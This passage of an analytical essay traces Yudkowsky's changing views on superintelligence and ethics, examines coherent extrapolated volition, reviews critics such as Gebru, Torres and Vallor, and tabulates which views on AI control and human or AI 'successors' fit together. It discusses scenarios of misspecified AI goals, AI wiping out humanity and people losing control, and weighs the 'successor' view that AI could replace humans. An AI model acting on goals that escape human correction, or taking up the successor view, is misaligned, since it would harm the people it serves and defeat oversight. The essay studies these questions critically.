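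Yudkowsky described his old view and its failure in a series of essays from 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls that he had worked out his own code of ethics by reasoning, so he couldn't believe people who told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good. He pointed out that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee, and he concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". But the chimpanzee example shows only that ethics requires some intelligence, not that intelligence is enough to make someone ethical.

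By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It went roughly like this:

1. Life either has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good, so that possibility can't affect any decision.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. They have argued about it for so long that it is probably too hard for humans to discover.
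5. They should build a superintelligence to discover it for them.

The second step is sound. Let q be the chance that life has a meaning, and let B and N be the values of building and not building a superintelligence if it does. The expected values are

building: q · B + (1 − q) · 0
not building: q · N + (1 − q) · 0.

The last terms are equal, so the choice depends only on whether B is greater than N. Yudkowsky later remarked that the value doesn't have to be zero, because the terms would also cancel if everything were worth 100. The equations don't show that B is greater than N, so he had to assume that a superintelligence would find the meaning of life and act on it.

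He told people who feared the machine might wipe out humanity that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong. His argument leaves out the possibility they were worried about, which is that killing everyone would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traces the mistake to his unexamined assumption that if something was right, some argument for it would compel any mind. No argument can make a thermostat care about the poor, and a much more intelligent machine might understand the argument perfectly and still not care.

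Bostrom had made much the same objection in their 1998 exchange. He noted that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that a superintelligence might recognize good and bad without any motive to act accordingly. He wanted designers to give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival highly.

Yudkowsky argued that if the designers made a mistake, a far more powerful mind would carry it to its conclusion. He imagined an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" keeping people alive for trillions of years, unable to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. He thought it better to program the AI to look for correct answers than to give it a particular set. His worry about fixed values was reasonable, and people who work on AI safety still share it. But an AI can look for correct answers only if something in its design determines what makes an answer correct.

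He later saw this himself. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he admits that he had avoided thinking about where a superintelligence would get the procedure for discovering morality if he couldn't write it into the first AI. He might have hoped that the first AI would design a better one, which would find the procedure. But the first AI would need a way to tell which designs were better at finding it. People would still have to give the first AI something it couldn't get elsewhere, however many AIs came after it.

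In 1997 Yudkowsky also addressed the objection, usually credited to David Hume, that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is. He answered that a similar argument would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing seems to need another real thing to come from. He decided that the problem must lie outside anything humans can conceive, and took this as one more reason to build a superintelligence. In his answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he used Hume's point against his old position. In his example, designers try to teach an AI what is valuable by showing it happy, smiling people. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is clever enough, it might cover the universe with microscopic smiley faces, and greater intelligence alone would not prevent this.

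Leaving a purpose open can be reasonable if people can recognise a good answer when they find one. Medical researchers look for cures without knowing what they will find, but they know what would count as a cure. Students go to university partly to discover what they want to do, and they can usually tell when a subject bores them. The young Yudkowsky had no such way to check a machine's answer about the meaning of life. If the machine had answered that it was to make paperclips, he would have had to accept this or admit that he already had some idea of the right answer.

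### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a replacement called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished they were. It should then act on the wishes people would share.

He illustrated the first part with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. Someone who knows it is in box B serves him better by giving him box B, because he wants the diamond and would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

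This proposal avoids the circularity in Yudkowsky's earlier view. The machine starts from what people care about and corrects their mistakes, so it no longer has to find a purpose that would compel every possible mind. The goal also rules out some outcomes, such as the smiley faces, because hardly anyone would want them after thinking it over.

A smaller circularity remains, because somebody has to choose how the machine extrapolates people's wishes. It might imagine them with more knowledge, more time to talk to one another, or less selfishness, and each version could give a different answer. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to extrapolate in whatever way people would themselves wish, but more than one method may pass that test. Suppose one method consults only living adults, and those adults, once better informed, approve of that choice. Another includes children and animals, and everyone it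 consults approves of including them. Both methods would pass the test, so someone would have to choose between them beforehand.

The shared wishes may not exist either. Suppose three people rank three futures as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | People stay in charge | People merge with AI | AI replaces people |
| Ben | People merge with AI | AI replaces people | People stay in charge |
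| Carla | AI replaces people | People stay in charge | People merge with AI |

Two of the three prefer staying in charge to merging, two prefer merging to being replaced, and two prefer being replaced to staying in charge. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever future the machine picks, a majority would prefer another. The philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. More knowledge might bring the three rankings into agreement, but nothing guarantees it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine should act only where people's wishes agree, which is safer but might leave it with little to do on the questions that divide advocates.

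It would also be hard to tell whether the plan had worked. If the machine reported that people would want something they now find appalling, the report could be correct or the result of a bug, and only hypothetical people would be qualified to judge. A limited human veto would help with this.

The proposal doesn't give a reason to build a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky didn't mainly intend it to. People might, on reflection, wish that nobody had built such a machine, but they would learn this only after it was built.

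### Disagreement or incoherence

Some well-known critics reject the whole project. Several of them have found no contradiction in it but disagree with its advocates about what matters.

Pope Leo XIV objects on grounds of values. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. In Catholic teaching, a person's worth doesn't depend on what he or she can do, so a machine's greater ability at everything would not justify replacing anyone. This contradicts the successor view but doesn't make it incoherent, because someone can consistently rank minds by their abilities. The Pope's position is compatible with much of the human-benefit view, since the Church has run hospitals for centuries.

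Becker thinks the movement offers salvation through technology. He says its followers turn every problem into a technical one and then promise to go beyond all limits, including death. He considers this religious hope false and convenient for the people who make money from it. But a hope can resemble a religion and still be coherent, and a drug that slowed ageing would work just as well on people who wanted it for religious reasons. Becker does identify a mismatch between ends and means when advocates expect a smarter machine to solve a political problem, such as who gets the drug.

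Gebru and Torres criticize singularitarianism together with transhumanism, Extropianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the goal of building AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and argues that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement. The evidence in Jaiswal's summary includes prominent members' preoccupation with IQ and transhumanism's beginnings among eugenicists.

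If the charge is right, it is a reason to distrust the people involved and to examine whom their systems harm, but it doesn't show that their purposes are incoherent. Researchers who study discrimination routinely use correlation, a statistical idea introduced by Francis Galton, who also founded eugenics. The history is most relevant to the successor view, because someone who would replace humanity with more intelligent beings is ranking lives by intelligence, as eugenicists did. It is less relevant to a purpose such as curing malaria, which involves no such ranking.

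Torres, who used to belong to the longtermist movement, observes in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that accelerationists and "doomers" like Yudkowsky picture much the same good future, in which people become digital, spread through space and live forever, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. This makes both camps look more coherent, since people can share a goal and disagree about the risk of pursuing it. But a public debate between them leaves out everyone who doesn't want that future.

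O'Sullivan speaks for many of those people when he complains that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from warehouse workers under algorithmic management and people under automated surveillance. This is a complaint about priorities, so an advocate could accept all his examples and still think the future matters more, or support both causes.

Vallor comes closest to finding a real confusion. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio could have answered that he meant only superhuman performance, which is a harmless use of the word. The confusion arises when someone goes on to conclude that such a system is greater than a human being and so deserves to inherit the future, because "superhuman" has then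 changed its meaning from better at tasks to better altogether.

Some arguments for the successor view do depend on this shift between the two meanings, especially those in which greater worth follows directly from greater intelligence. Faggella's doesn't, because he requires a successor to have more than intelligence. Vallor weakens her case a little by stating flatly that today's AI tools are "dark inside". Nobody can yet test that claim, and her point about the two meanings doesn't need it.

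### Which claims fit together

An advocate's purpose has to fit with what they expect to happen. The table combines the two purposes with the growth claim and the end-of-control claim. A combination is consistent if all its parts could be true together, even if that is unlikely.

| Who directs history afterwards | Purpose | With an intelligence explosion | With gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
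| People | Human benefit | Consistent | Consistent |
| People | Successors | Only if people choose to make room for them | The same, with longer to choose |
| AI | Human benefit | Only if the AI looks after people | The same, with more chances to correct it |
| AI | Successors | Consistent if they have what makes them worth creating | The same, with longer to find out |

The growth claim affects how much time people have to ensure the conditions hold, but not whether a combination is consistent. After a fast intelligence explosion, people may have no time left.

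The third row is the hardest for advocates who expect people to lose control and still promise them a wonderful life. Their position is consistent, but the promise depends on people getting the AI's goals right before they lose the ability to change them. Good began in the first row, with his docile machine, and moved to the third when he stopped believing that people would stay in control. He didn't think the machines would look after people, so he gave up the purpose as well.
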